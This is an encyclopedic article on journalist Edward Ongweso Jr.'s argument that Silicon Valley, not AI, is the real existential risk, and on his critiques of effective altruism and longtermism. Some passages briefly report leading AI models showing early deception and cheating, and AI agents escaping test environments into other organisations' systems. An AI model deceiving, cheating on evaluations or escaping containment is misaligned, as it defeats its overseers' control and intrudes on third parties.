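# Edward Ongweso Jr.'s critique of AI boosterism and existential-risk ideology

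## Who Ongweso is and the debate he entered

Edward Ongweso Jr. is an American technology journalist who argues that the main danger in artificial intelligence (AI) is the industry that builds it. In a June 2023 essay for the American magazine The Nation, he wrote that "Silicon Valley, not AI, is the existential risk to humanity." Some people in the industry promise an AI with nearly godlike powers, and some warn that AI could wipe humanity out. Ongweso thinks both the promises and the warnings distract from what AI companies are already doing and make those companies stronger.

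Ongweso was responding to a one-sentence statement, signed by more than 350 AI executives, engineers and researchers, that ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He denied that any such threat exists and gave three reasons for seeing Silicon Valley itself as a risk on that scale. First, he wrote that the industry's thinking is deeply hostile to democracy. Second, he argued that the search for profit amplifies this hostility, because firms make money from tools for surveillance, control and killing over which the public has almost no say. Third, he argued that regulation cannot remove these traits because they go back to the beginnings of computing. If he is right about the third point, a better AI law would not help much, which helps explain why he proposes heavy taxes on venture capital and public seizure of computing infrastructure.

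### Career

Ongweso was a staff writer at Motherboard, Vice's technology section, from 2019 to 2023, according to the DuckDuckGo listing for his personal website. His Vice author page lists his subjects as labour, cryptocurrency and Silicon Valley. He covered the bankruptcy of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, for Motherboard, which ran the headline that Bankman-Fried "Was Supposed to Be Different. He Wasn't." Bankman-Fried was also a leading donor to effective altruism, a movement that Ongweso later attacked.

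Besides reporting, Ongweso has worked as an organiser and as a researcher on how Silicon Valley's business model was changing labour, according to the Social Science Research Council's profile *Edward Ongweso Jr*. The profile also lists him as finance editor of Logic(s), a magazine of technology criticism. Since 2020 he has co-hosted the podcast This Machine Kills with Jathan Sadowski, who teaches at Monash University in Australia. The podcast covers the political economy of technology, meaning how ownership, finance and political power shape what an economy produces and who gains.

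After Vice, he wrote a series of columns for The Nation and published most of his later writing on AI in his newsletter, The Tech Bubble. The technology writer Molly White recommends it to her readers as a publication about how people finance, develop and deploy technology. That order reflects his priorities, as he usually discusses the financing before the technology itself.

### What he means by "Luddite"

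On the newsletter's "About" page, which Newsletterly's *The Tech Bubble* reproduces, Ongweso calls himself an "evangelical Luddite". The shorter biography at Reletter's *The Tech Bubble* runs "writer, Luddite, decel, degenerate". ("Decel", short for decelerationist, is an insult that enthusiasts for faster AI throw at people who want to slow it down.)

In ordinary use, a Luddite is someone who fears new machines or fails to understand them. The investor and White House adviser David Friedberg used the word in roughly this sense when he dismissed the idea that AI will destroy jobs as "a Luddite idea". Michigan Public's *Get with the times* (2026) reported the remark in June 2026, as New York State moved towards a pause on new data centres. Sadowski had already objected to this usage in Monash Lens' *I'm a Luddite. You should be one, too* (2021), writing that it rests on misconceptions about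 the original Luddites, English textile workers of the early nineteenth century who destroyed weaving machinery at night. Historians commonly read those attacks as a fight over wages and the control of work, in which workers targeted the machines because employers were using them against the workers.

Ongweso seems to use "Luddite" in Sadowski's sense. While at Motherboard, he appeared on *The Long March Through The Applications*, an episode of the podcast The Antifada, and discussed what a twenty-first-century Luddite would be. The episode's premise was that capitalists have used technology to make life worse for most people. In The Nation, he complained that the public plays virtually no part in deciding what gets built, by whom, with whose money and for what reason. His proposals also fit this reading, since he doesn't seem to object to computers as such. In Boston Review's *The Plot Against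 Finance*, he suggested that a public body might seize computing infrastructure and then either shut it down or run it publicly to drive private firms out of business.

Friedberg's insult was about a forecast, whereas Ongweso calls himself a Luddite to make a claim about who should decide. Someone could consistently think that AI will create plenty of jobs and still be a Luddite in Ongweso's sense. The Canadian critic Paris Marx, in Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences*, calls the name Luddite "a badge of honor" and accuses the industry of rewriting the history behind it.

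### A method from the gig economy

Ongweso's approach to AI comes largely from his work on Uber, gig labour and venture capital (funding young companies in exchange for a share of them). He mainly asks who pays for AI, who owns it and who ends up being controlled.

In Boston Review, Ongweso describes how investors put a high valuation on a start-up, which then spends their money fighting competitors and governments that might restrain it. Over time the company turns this spending into political power, which it uses to reshape markets and city rules so that its business can survive once the cheap capital is gone. He names Uber, Lyft and Airbnb as firms that managed this. Meanwhile, the investors can sell their stakes at the inflated price. On this view, a company can lose money for years and still be winning, so its losses are weak evidence that it will fail. Ongweso applies this argument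 to AI, which sets him apart from critics who expect the AI bubble to burst any day. In 2024 he noted that people had been waiting for the technology bubble to pop for more than a decade.

Some of the money behind firms that cut labour costs came from workers' retirement savings, not only from rich investors. In 1979 the US government relaxed the "prudent man rule", which had limited the risks that pension managers could take, and pension funds began to put much more into venture capital. Ongweso puts the size of the venture capital industry at $100–200 million in the 1970s and says it had reached $4 billion when the 1980s closed. He wants to reverse the industry's access to pension money.

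In two newsletter essays of early 2025, "Uber's Bastards" and its sequel, Ongweso followed the ride-hailing model of controlling workers into other trades. According to the archive of his newsletter, *The Tech Bubble*, the sequel is about "algorithmic overseers", software that does a supervisor's job, in on-demand services. In a 2025 interview on the podcast Millennials Are Killing Capitalism, *The Obscurant Function of 'Artificial Intelligence' with Edward Ongweso Jr*, he argues that the phrase "artificial intelligence" hides a set of ordinary digital technologies and algorithms that serve corporate aims. He also traces modern computing to the techniques nineteenth-century planters used to measure and drive enslaved labour. That lineage is suggestive, but a resemblance between plantation accounting and workplace software does not show that the software has the same purpose everywhere, or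 that nobody could build it for a different one.

More generally, asking who profits is a good way to find out why an executive might want people to believe a prediction, but it doesn't show whether the prediction is true. This hardly mattered with Uber, because Ongweso's subject was the business itself, but it matters much more when the prediction is that a machine could kill everyone.

### The debate

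People who make that prediction and people who dispute it use the same terms. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is an AI system able to do the full range of human intellectual work, and a *superintelligence* would go well beyond that. An *existential risk*, or x-risk, is a risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* (2025) describes a range from loss of control to extinction, so a critic who finds the extinction scenarios absurd still has to address loss of control.

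Much of the worry grew up around effective altruism and longtermism. *Effective altruism* (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to find how to do the most good, and it is a major funder of AI safety research. *Longtermism* is the view that effects on the far future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Longtermists can care a great deal about even a small chance of extinction, because extinction would also prevent all the lives that might have come later. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, critics of the field, count both among seven ideologies they group under the acronym TESCREAL.

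*AI boosters* are people who promote AI as a great benefit and treat its spread as desirable or inevitable. The journalist Garrison Lovely describes them in *Can Humanity Survive AI*, the January 2024 cover story of the socialist magazine Jacobin. Lovely writes that boosters such as the investor Marc Andreessen expect AGI to bring an indefinite golden age of abundance, and that they fear heavy-handed regulation far more than the technology itself.

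*AI doomers* think that advanced AI may well destroy humanity. The name is informal and often hostile. In *My Cover Story in Jacobin*, Lovely stresses that most of them do not imagine a machine that wakes up and turns evil. They usually fear that a very capable system will have some goal of its own and that people will be in the way. People often reply that someone could just unplug it. Lovely answers that a model powerful enough to threaten humanity would probably be the most valuable thing in existence, and that unplugging the New York Stock Exchange might be easier. This argument is as much about corporate power as about machines, and Ongweso could accept most of it.

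Boosters and doomers agree that AGI is possible and would transform the world, and some people have belonged to both groups. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known doomer, founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 to speed up the *Singularity*, the moment when technological change becomes too fast to follow. "My first allegiance is to the Singularity, not humanity," he had declared in 1998, as Arc recounts. Later he decided that AI would endanger human survival. His history fits Ongweso's suspicion that the hopes and the fears have the same source, but it fits less well with the idea that the fears are salesmanship, since Yudkowsky gave up the goal he had founded his institute to pursue.

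Ongweso has traced the idea of machine rule to a time before computers. *On the Origins of Dune's Butlerian Jihad* (2025) goes back to the English novelist Samuel Butler, whose name Frank Herbert borrowed in his novel *Dune* for a revolt against thinking machines. In 1863, four years after Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Butler wrote to a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving much as animals do and would in time make humans "the inferior race". He thought the subjection had already begun, with more people every day "bound down as slaves to tend them". Ongweso reads the letter as a response to the Industrial Revolution, and Butler's remark about slaves could describe workers in a cotton mill without assuming that machines can think.

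A third group rejects both the promise and the prophecy. Ongweso belongs here, with company that does not always agree with him or with itself:

- The AI Now Institute, a research organisation, warns in AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (2025) that the industry's current path will disenfranchise large parts of the public. It holds this to be true "whether or not the technology even works well".
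- The novelist and activist Cory Doctorow worries about the "reverse centaur". A centaur, in automation theory, is a person whom a machine assists, and the reverse is a person whom the machine rides. Salon (2026) reports his remedy, which is to pop the AI bubble and salvage what is useful.
- The computer scientist Cal Newport makes a technical case. "We have no idea how to create such machines," writes Newport, in *Superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm* (2026), and he expects that scaling up language models will not be nearly enough.

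Unlike AI Now's position, Newport's depends on a forecast about AI capabilities that further progress could prove wrong. Ongweso's 2023 essay makes both kinds of argument. He says flatly that AI poses no existential threat, which is a claim about the technology, but his three charges against Silicon Valley would still stand if that claim were wrong.

The labels can mislead, partly because writers on the left disagree about where doomers belong. *Toward AI Realism*, a 2024 essay in the journal Spectre, introduces them as "extreme critics" of AI, at the far end of a range of criticism that begins with complaints about bias and stolen data. Ongweso sees the people who warn of extinction as much closer to the companies than to the critics.

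### His main texts on AI

The Nation's author page *Edward Ongweso Jr* lists four pieces from the summer of 2023, which together contain most of his later themes. His Boston Review essay appeared in the magazine's Fall 2024 issue as part of a forum, led by the writer Evgeny Morozov, on what AI could have been without the military and the market. On 5 December, a notice on the mailing list Nexa (2024) announced the forum and named Ongweso among the respondents.

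The newsletter essays are longer and angrier. Ongweso gives a guide to them at the start of *The Silicon Valley Consensus & the "AI Economy"* (*The Tech Bubble*, 2025). "Silicon Valley Consensus" is his name for the coalition and political programme behind the AI building boom. The guide begins with two essays that predate those in the table, one on AI and eugenics and the other on AI, slavery and surveillance. The later dates below come from *The Tech Bubble*'s archive.

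| Date | Text | Outlet | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | "Abolish Venture Capitalism" | The Nation | Why venture capitalists should not steer the economy |
| 7 June 2023 | "AI Doesn't Pose an Existential Risk—but Silicon Valley Does" | The Nation | Extinction warnings and the industry's hostility to democracy |
| 23 June 2023 | "Eugenics, Environmental Ruin, and Surveillance" | The Nation | The origins of California's technology industry |
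| 13 July 2023 | "Silicon Valley's Quest to Build God and Control Humanity" | The Nation | The future that technology capitalists want |
| Fall 2024 issue | "The Plot Against Finance" | Boston Review | The asset bubble behind AI, and public alternatives |
| 8 December 2024 | "The phony comforts of useful idiots" | Ongweso's newsletter | A reply to the journalist Casey Newton's attack on AI sceptics |
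| 3 March 2025 | "The Silicon Valley Consensus & AI Capex (Part 1)" | Ongweso's newsletter | Overbuilding of data centres and their energy supply |
| 1 June 2025 | "AI, indulgences, and the false promise of salvation" | Ongweso's newsletter | Moral costs of the AI economy |
| 8 September 2025 | "The Silicon Valley Consensus & the 'AI Economy'" | The Tech Bubble | Who sustains the AI bubble |
| 19 September 2025 | "On the Origins of Dune's Butlerian Jihad" | Ongweso's newsletter | Samuel Butler and the idea of machine supremacy |
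| Probably December 2025 | "The AI Bubble in 2026 (1/4)" | Reletter listing | First of four planned parts on the bubble |

The last essay has 2026 in its title but most likely came out in the final weeks of 2025. Reletter lists it directly after an issue of 28 November and dates both "a month ago". By May 2026, Newsletterly had marked The Tech Bubble as inactive, and its latest post was about four months old. The newsletter's case against the AI boom therefore describes the industry roughly as it stood at the end of 2025.

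## How he argues that extinction warnings serve the industry

The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published the 22-word extinction statement on 30 May 2023. The chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the statement, which proposes no policy. Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, quotes the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, saying that a long list of remedies "dilutes the message". Ongweso's reply, "AI Doesn't Pose an Existential Risk—but Silicon Valley Does", appeared in The Nation eight days after the statement.

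### The argument of the 2023 essay

Ongweso opens by calling the signatories a "coalition of the willing", the US government's name for its allies in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The government justified the invasion by claiming that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, which turned out not to exist. Ongweso says the AI threat does not exist either.

Ongweso writes that the people who predict extinction are the ones building the technology, and that their predictions drown out stories about harm that AI already does. He lists the theft of artists' work, the control of workers, the spread of private surveillance, and the replacement of employees with algorithms and underpaid workers in the Global South.

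Following Brian Merchant, then technology columnist at the Los Angeles Times, Ongweso calls AI companies' warnings about extinction a marketing strategy. He argues that the warnings create interest in the companies' products, let them dictate the terms of regulation, and protect the established firms while they build AI into what they already sell.

Ongweso points to the conduct of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Altman had threatened to pull OpenAI out of the European Union if the bloc went ahead with its AI rules, which is odd for someone who thinks AI is that dangerous. In Ongweso's telling, Altman had also proposed that only firms rich enough to invest in safety should be allowed to develop AI. Roose describes the proposal more neutrally, as a government licence for makers of the largest models. Either version could lead to *regulatory capture*, in which an industry turns the rules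 meant to restrain it into an advantage for itself. This can happen even if nobody intends it, because a giant company can afford to qualify for a licence more easily than a start-up can.

Ongweso spends the rest of the essay arguing that the industry is itself a "societal-scale risk", the statement's own phrase, for three reasons. The first is its hostility to democracy. He quotes the investor Peter Thiel, who wrote in 2009 that he no longer believed freedom and democracy were compatible, and describes the libertarian investors who backed a self-governing enclave in Honduras. His most relevant example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who told NBC in May 2023 that the AI companies should set the limits themselves because nobody in government could get it right. The second reason is the industry's search for profit, which he illustrates with Palantir's work on deportations and Israeli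 exports of spyware. The third is that regulation cannot change the industry's character, which he argues from the history linking computing to plantations.

Much of this evidence is about people who didn't raise the alarm. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) names neither Thiel nor Schmidt among its notable signatories. Thiel's politics do little to explain why a professor in Montreal fears AI, though they may explain a lot about Silicon Valley.

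Ongweso made a broader version of the argument that year on the podcast The Dig, with Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, and Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute. Silber's *Newsletter #77* summarises him as arguing that people who celebrate AI and people who cower from it both treat it as a radical break with the past, which hides its ordinary function of strengthening the capitalists who own it. This version doesn't require anyone to be lying, since sincere warnings of doom would have the same effect as a sales pitch.

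### Three claims that need separate evidence

Ongweso moves between three claims: that extinction warnings benefit the established AI companies, that they draw attention away from present harms, and that there is no threat of extinction. The first two could be true even if the third is false. Flood warnings benefit a firm that sells flood barriers and may lead a town to neglect its roads, but neither effect is evidence about whether the river will rise.

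Ongweso supports his denial of any threat with the Iraq analogy and no technical argument. The analogy is a fair reminder that powerful people can agree on a danger that isn't there. But inspectors could check the claim about Iraq by searching for weapons, which they can't do for a machine that doesn't exist yet. To rule out such a machine, Ongweso would need an argument about what AI systems could become. Newport at least attempts one. AI companies expect their models to program better versions of themselves until superintelligence arrives, and Newport dismisses this as a trope that futurists have peddled since the 1960s, though an old idea can still come true.

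The evidence has also changed since 2023. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who signed the statement, chairs the International AI Safety Report. In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), he says several concerns "were only theoretical until this year", and the article mentions early signs of deception and cheating in some leading models. According to a 2026 essay in Common Dreams, several labs have disclosed that AI agents left their test environments and got into other organisations' systems.

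Such incidents show that developers can fail to contain a system they are testing, and loss of control is one step in the usual argument that AI could cause human extinction. They do not show that a system could overpower everyone who opposed it, or that it would try to. The agents were pursuing tasks that people had given them. Extinction is still a conjecture on this evidence, but Ongweso now needs an argument for his claim that "there is no existential threat here," and he hasn't supplied one.

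A critic can put present harms first without denying that AI might pose extreme risks. Brookings accepts that highly capable AI might pose such risks, but prioritizes present harms on the grounds that they are more urgent and researchers have limited resources.

### Whether the warnings drown out present harms

This is the easiest of the three claims to test, and Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, have tested part of it. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they ran three online survey experiments between February and June 2024. They recruited 10,800 people, most of them in the United States and 1,500 in the United Kingdom.

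Participants in the treatment groups read five news headlines with their opening lines. One group read about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines to read like the New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the later studies, how likely those outcomes were and how much they would matter.

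As one would expect, the existential headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a scale from 1 to 5 in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study, they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause immediate harm by 0.18 points, though the evidence for this effect was weaker in the third. In every group of the third study, participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

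One result was consistent with Ongweso's argument. In the second study, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. But the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance once the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and the larger third study found no such drop.

The claim that extinction warnings distract individual readers from present harms looks wrong, at least for a short dose of headlines. But Ongweso's complaint was that the warnings drown out stories. The experiment couldn't test which stories reach readers, because the researchers chose what everyone read. People can also worry more about everything at once, whereas a newspaper has limited space and a minister has limited time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats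 the experiments as evidence against distraction in individual minds, but leaves the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can push documented harms out of view.

Evidence about institutions is thinner and mixed. *Big bang, low bar* notes that existential risk had reached the White House and 10 Downing Street even before the British government's AI summit in November 2023. But the declaration 28 countries signed there also recognised existing harms, as Garrison Lovely reports in *Can Humanity Survive AI*. Lovely also quotes Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who admitted in 2022 that some people working on long-term AI policy "tend to ignore, minimize, or just not consider" immediate problems. Deborah Raji, a computer scientist who studies discriminatory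 AI, told Lovely that the safety camp has far more money and power than the people working on present harms and can push its agenda more directly.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, finds little support for the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, because attention to those harms has held steady or grown alongside it. This is good evidence that talk of extinction hasn't displaced concern about present harms outright. But Ongweso's argument depends on whether those harms would have received even more attention without it, which the evidence can't settle.

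Events in 2026 complicate his argument. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) suggests that public anger about data centres is a large part of why one researcher's warning of extinction drew more than 100 million views that September, when similar warnings had drawn far fewer. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64% of respondents said building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about electricity prices. If Lichtenberg is right, complaints about AI's present harms made people more receptive to the extinction warning.

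### Who gains from the warnings

Ongweso was partly right that the warnings came from the people making AI. The heads of three leading labs signed the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, along with many of their staff. But Roose reports that the statement went first to a few prominent experts, including Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google, and only then to the labs. Nearly 700 people signed, most of them academics, according to *Can Humanity Survive AI*. The statement also lists the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, the constitutional lawyer Laurence Tribe and Angela Kane, a former UN disarmament chief, none of whom would obviously gain from higher chatbot sales.

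Lovely also noticed that nobody from Amazon, Apple, IBM or the leading makers of AI hardware signed the warning, and no Meta executive did. If talk of extinction sold AI, one would expect these companies to sign too, since they have so much of it to sell. Ongweso could answer that the warning benefits the frontier labs, which did sign, by making their products sound powerful. That answer is reasonable, but it narrows his charge from the industry to a few firms.

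The charge is fairly strong against Altman. Lovely reports that he quickly withdrew the threat to leave Europe. Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, meanwhile lobbied to keep systems like ChatGPT out of the EU's AI law, but eventually failed. Altman was asking governments to regulate systems that OpenAI had not yet built, but in November 2023 he said that current models, including those the company was selling, were fine and needed no heavy regulation, "probably not even for the next couple of generations".

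Raji suggested to Lovely that if the technology giants have to be villains, they would prefer to be abstract and distant ones. Lovely finds this more plausible than the idea that they want people to think their products will kill them, and Altman's record supports his view. In January 2023, Altman described the worst case as "lights out for all of us". In May, when he was under oath and senators asked him a similar question, he didn't mention extinction. If he had been using extinction as a sales pitch, he probably would have repeated it to his biggest audience.

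Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* finds a similar gap at Anthropic between the extreme danger its chief executive describes and the mild rules he proposes. This gap makes it easy to dismiss him as another executive trying to shape regulation. Transformer sees both calculation and political caution in his proposals. People who fear extinction are exasperated at being associated with industry. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, the largest funder of AI safety groups, told Lovely that the fear of extinction is "a very anti-industry belief to have". She said that if companies are building something that will kill everyone, the law should restrict them very stringently.

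### The resignations and regulation of 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were gambling with people's lives. He anticipated Ongweso's objection, writing that "this is not a marketing stunt". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that he left after four months, two months before his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still held equity in OpenAI. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Hubinger also put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and such statements would be an odd way to advertise Anthropic.

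Bengio went further on 8 October, in a post titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. These companies depend heavily on skilled staff, so the advice works against their interests. A year earlier, he had blamed the race between them, as *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines* reported (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). Bengio has a stake in the subject, since his non-profit, LawZero, had raised $30 million by June 2025 from donors including Open Philanthropy (Fortune, 2025). But LawZero aims to build safer systems away from commercial pressure, and its funding gives him no reason to promote OpenAI or Anthropic.

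Neither man fits the marketing account. It is less clear whether a July 2026 letter does. In it, more than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" AI development, Lichtenberg reports. A slower pace could cost their employers money, but it could also benefit companies already in the lead, particularly if they help design the tools.

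Washington's actions are mixed evidence too. An October 2026 Lawfare article on the administration's "De Facto AI Model Licensing System" describes how the Commerce Department used export controls on 12 June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. Anthropic would not have lost its best products for almost three weeks if it had dictated the terms of its own regulation. Yet the arrangement Lawfare describes resembles the licensing Altman asked for in 2023, and a start-up might find it much harder than OpenAI does to negotiate with the government before each release.

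The same doubt applies to the three main proposals before Congress, none of which had become law by 4 December. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. One would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. Large companies would carry much of that burden, so the bills as they stand don't look like favours to incumbents. Ongweso's account would be stronger if lobbying removed the liability and left only the expensive paperwork.

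### Disagreement among the industry's critics

Lovely shares much of Ongweso's view of the companies and ends his Jacobin essay, *Can Humanity Survive AI*, with the words "capitalism versus humanity". But he draws the opposite lesson about extinction. He argues that if technologists are the only people who take the danger seriously, policymakers will listen to them, and socialists will have given up their say in policy. Ongweso habitually asks who pays, and Lovely discloses that he has volunteered in effective altruism and received a one-off grant from one of its funds for publishing work at a New York news outlet.

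The Common Dreams essay, by a veteran of peace and anti-racist movements, calls the uncontrolled race to build stronger AI the most urgent threat humanity faces. The writer wants unions and climate groups to demand democratic control of AI, including licences for training large new systems and a moratorium on new data centres for the biggest models until their developers meet enforceable standards. When Altman proposed licensing, Ongweso took it as a sign of self-interest. Whether licensing protects the public or established AI companies probably depends on who writes the conditions and how much they cost to meet.

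An April 2026 editorial in The Nation endorsed Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's call to stop expanding data centres until the law addresses the "existential harm AI poses to our society" (vanden Heuvel, 2026). That phrase can cover ruined livelihoods as easily as extinction, so the editorial doesn't quite contradict the 2023 essay. But it does show the left, and even The Nation, now using a word that Ongweso had treated as the industry's bait.

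Scherer makes the argument closest to Ongweso's in *The Real AI Threat is the Bubble, not the Apocalypse*, a 2026 essay for the LPE Project, a network of legal scholars who study political economy. Scherer criticises Senator Bernie Sanders for warning of superintelligence and meeting Eliezer Yudkowsky. He argues that anyone who accepts that AI is about to transform the world ends up debating policy on the industry's terms, and he thinks the financial bubble is the real danger.

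Scherer also makes a technical argument that is missing from Ongweso's essay. He writes that language models only predict text and understand nothing, and that AI agents are the same models linked together or connected to other software, so they often repeat and amplify errors. This argument looks weaker now, because such agents have since got out of their test environments and into other companies' systems, and it made no difference to those companies whether the agents understood what they were doing.

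The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus writes in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that the doomers mostly meant well and wanted to slow AI down. He argues that by insisting AGI was close, they instead gave the companies free publicity and convinced the White House that language models were vital to the nation. He adds that the melodrama drew attention away from cybercrime, misinformation and deepfake pornography.

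Altman has said something similar. *Can Humanity Survive AI* recounts a February 2023 tweet in which he said that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by helping DeepMind find early funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman had reasons to enjoy saying this, and a tweet is weak evidence for such a large causal claim.

Still, Marcus's version explains the warnings from Coxon and Bengio much better than the claim that such warnings are a marketing strategy, since honest people can give a warning that makes the companies richer. Part of his case rests on the view that language models were oversold, but accurate warnings would enrich the companies just as well, because investors and generals also want technology that really is powerful. Marcus himself wants society to work much harder on AI safety.

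## His case against effective altruism, longtermism and transhumanism

In November 2022, the month FTX collapsed, Ongweso wrote in the Vice article *OK WTF Is Longtermism* that moral frameworks like longtermism were "the real existential threats to humanity today", rather than rogue superintelligent AIs. His later essays extend the charge to transhumanism, the belief that people should use technology to overcome the limits of the human body and mind. Throughout, he argues that people who expect a wonderful enough future can use it to excuse almost anything they do now.

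### From charity to the far future

Ongweso traces effective altruism (EA) to the philosopher Peter Singer, who argued in 1972 that people should donate where it improves lives most, for example by reducing poverty and early death in the Global South. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who co-founded the Centre for Effective Altruism, extended this concern to people not yet born, who he thinks count as much as the living. If a trillion future lives depend on humanity's survival, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point saves ten billion lives on average, more than the number of people alive today. Ongweso objects that this reasoning would oblige people to let millions die today in exchange for a slightly lower risk of extinction.

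His main example is Sam Bankman-Fried. MacAskill met him at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and introduced him to "earning to give", taking a highly paid job in order to donate the money. Bankman-Fried later explained on a podcast why he had started FTX when his trading firm, Alameda Research, was already doing well. He said that doing good has no diminishing returns because "more good is more good".

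Caroline Ellison, who ran Alameda, applied the same idea to gambling. She wrote on her blog that endless double-or-nothing coin flips were "sort of" infinitely good, because the gains had no limit and you could lose no more than your net worth. But someone who bets everything on a fair coin ten times in a row has about one chance in a thousand of having any money left. And a gambler who bets customers' money can lose more than their own net worth.

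MacAskill responded to the collapse by saying that a clear-thinking effective altruist should strongly oppose the idea that ends justify means. Ongweso points to a 2017 article in which MacAskill and Benjamin Todd ruled out committing fraud for charity. They allowed, however, that a harmful career might be justified in exceptional circumstances, for instance if the expected benefits were 100 times the harms. Ongweso thinks limits this vague would let a longtermist trade in a bubble that will ruin millions of people. He has a point, because anyone who counts trillions of future lives among the benefits can easily reach a ratio of 100 to 1.

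His reading of Bankman-Fried's character is less convincing. After FTX collapsed, Bankman-Fried told the journalist Kelsey Piper in private messages that his talk of ethics had been largely a front. Most people would take this as a sign that philosophy had not been driving him. Ongweso instead sees a stronger commitment to longtermism, since a good reputation brings in money that can serve the far future. On this reading, Bankman-Fried's statements would count against longtermism whether he claimed to be sincere or cynical.

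Ongweso also stretches the philosopher Derek Parfit's "repugnant conclusion", which is that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives. Ongweso takes MacAskill's acceptance of this conclusion to mean that people today may have to live horrible lives to benefit later generations. But Parfit was comparing whole populations in which every life is worth living, and he didn't conclude that one generation may sacrifice another.

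Ongweso also defines EA inaccurately, as the idea that you do the most good by becoming as rich and powerful as possible. The Week's *What crypto's collapse means for effective altruism and long-termism* cites The Economist's finding that effective altruists gave most of their money to global health, development and animal welfare. Still, a lot of new money was going elsewhere. MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism* (2022) described donors putting millions into political committees and longtermist funds, including Bankman-Fried's FTX Future Fund. Bankman-Fried had a great deal of influence over a movement that was supposed to follow the evidence. According to Radical Philosophy's *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, the Future Fund committed $14 million to MacAskill's Centre for Effective Altruism while MacAskill was advising the fund.

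Effective altruism takes up only a paragraph of *Silicon Valley's Quest to Build God and Control Humanity*, Ongweso's July 2023 essay in *The Nation*. He says there that longtermism caught on in a technology sector already convinced that its products might be the most important ever made. Longtermism would appeal to people in that sector because, if trillions of lives depend on AI, those who build it have the most important job in history, and a union or regulator that gets in their way endangers all those lives.

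### The Singularity as a religion

Most of the July essay is about religion. Ongweso draws on the essayist Meghan O'Gieblyn. He writes that they both went from Christian fundamentalism to transhumanism and then became critics of technology.

O'Gieblyn found the earliest use of "transhuman" in an 1814 translation of Dante's *Paradiso*, where it describes a resurrection that words cannot convey. She argues that some Christians expected science to make people immortal long before computers existed. Alchemists made potions for this purpose. The Russian cosmists hoped to revive everyone who had ever died and then settle space, and a French Jesuit imagined machines forming a global network that would merge with human minds and then meet God.

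Ray Kurzweil, a director of engineering at Google when Ongweso wrote, predicts much the same things without God. He expects the Singularity by 2045, after which people will become immortal, bring back their dead relatives, colonise the stars and merge with superintelligent machines. He doesn't seem to mind the comparison, and wrote to O'Gieblyn that there was an "essential equivalence" between transhumanist and Christian metaphors for resurrection and consciousness.

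O'Gieblyn also noticed a difference between transhumanism and Christianity, which supports Ongweso's case more than the likeness does. Transhumanism, she writes, offered "a vision of redemption without the thorny problems of divine justice". In Kurzweil's version, humanity saves itself without the final judge Christians expect, so nobody has to answer for the people hurt along the way.

Ongweso finds even more Christian feeling in the investor Marc Andreessen's June 2023 essay "Why AI Will Save the World", though it appears more secular. Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor with infinite patience and compassion, "the machine version of infinite love". This reminded Ongweso of Bible school, where his teachers said that God's love was invisible but that accepting it would let him fulfil his potential. Andreessen's tutor offers the same transformation and also answers when a child talks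 to it.

Other writers have noticed the resemblance to religion. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, draws on the scholar Robert Geraci, who in 2008 described Kurzweil's predictions as a vision of paradise. A forecast that sounds like scripture can still come true, and Kurzweil's can be checked because it has a date. The religious reading is more useful for explaining why people want to believe him, and why they might put up with harm in the meantime, than for judging whether he is right.

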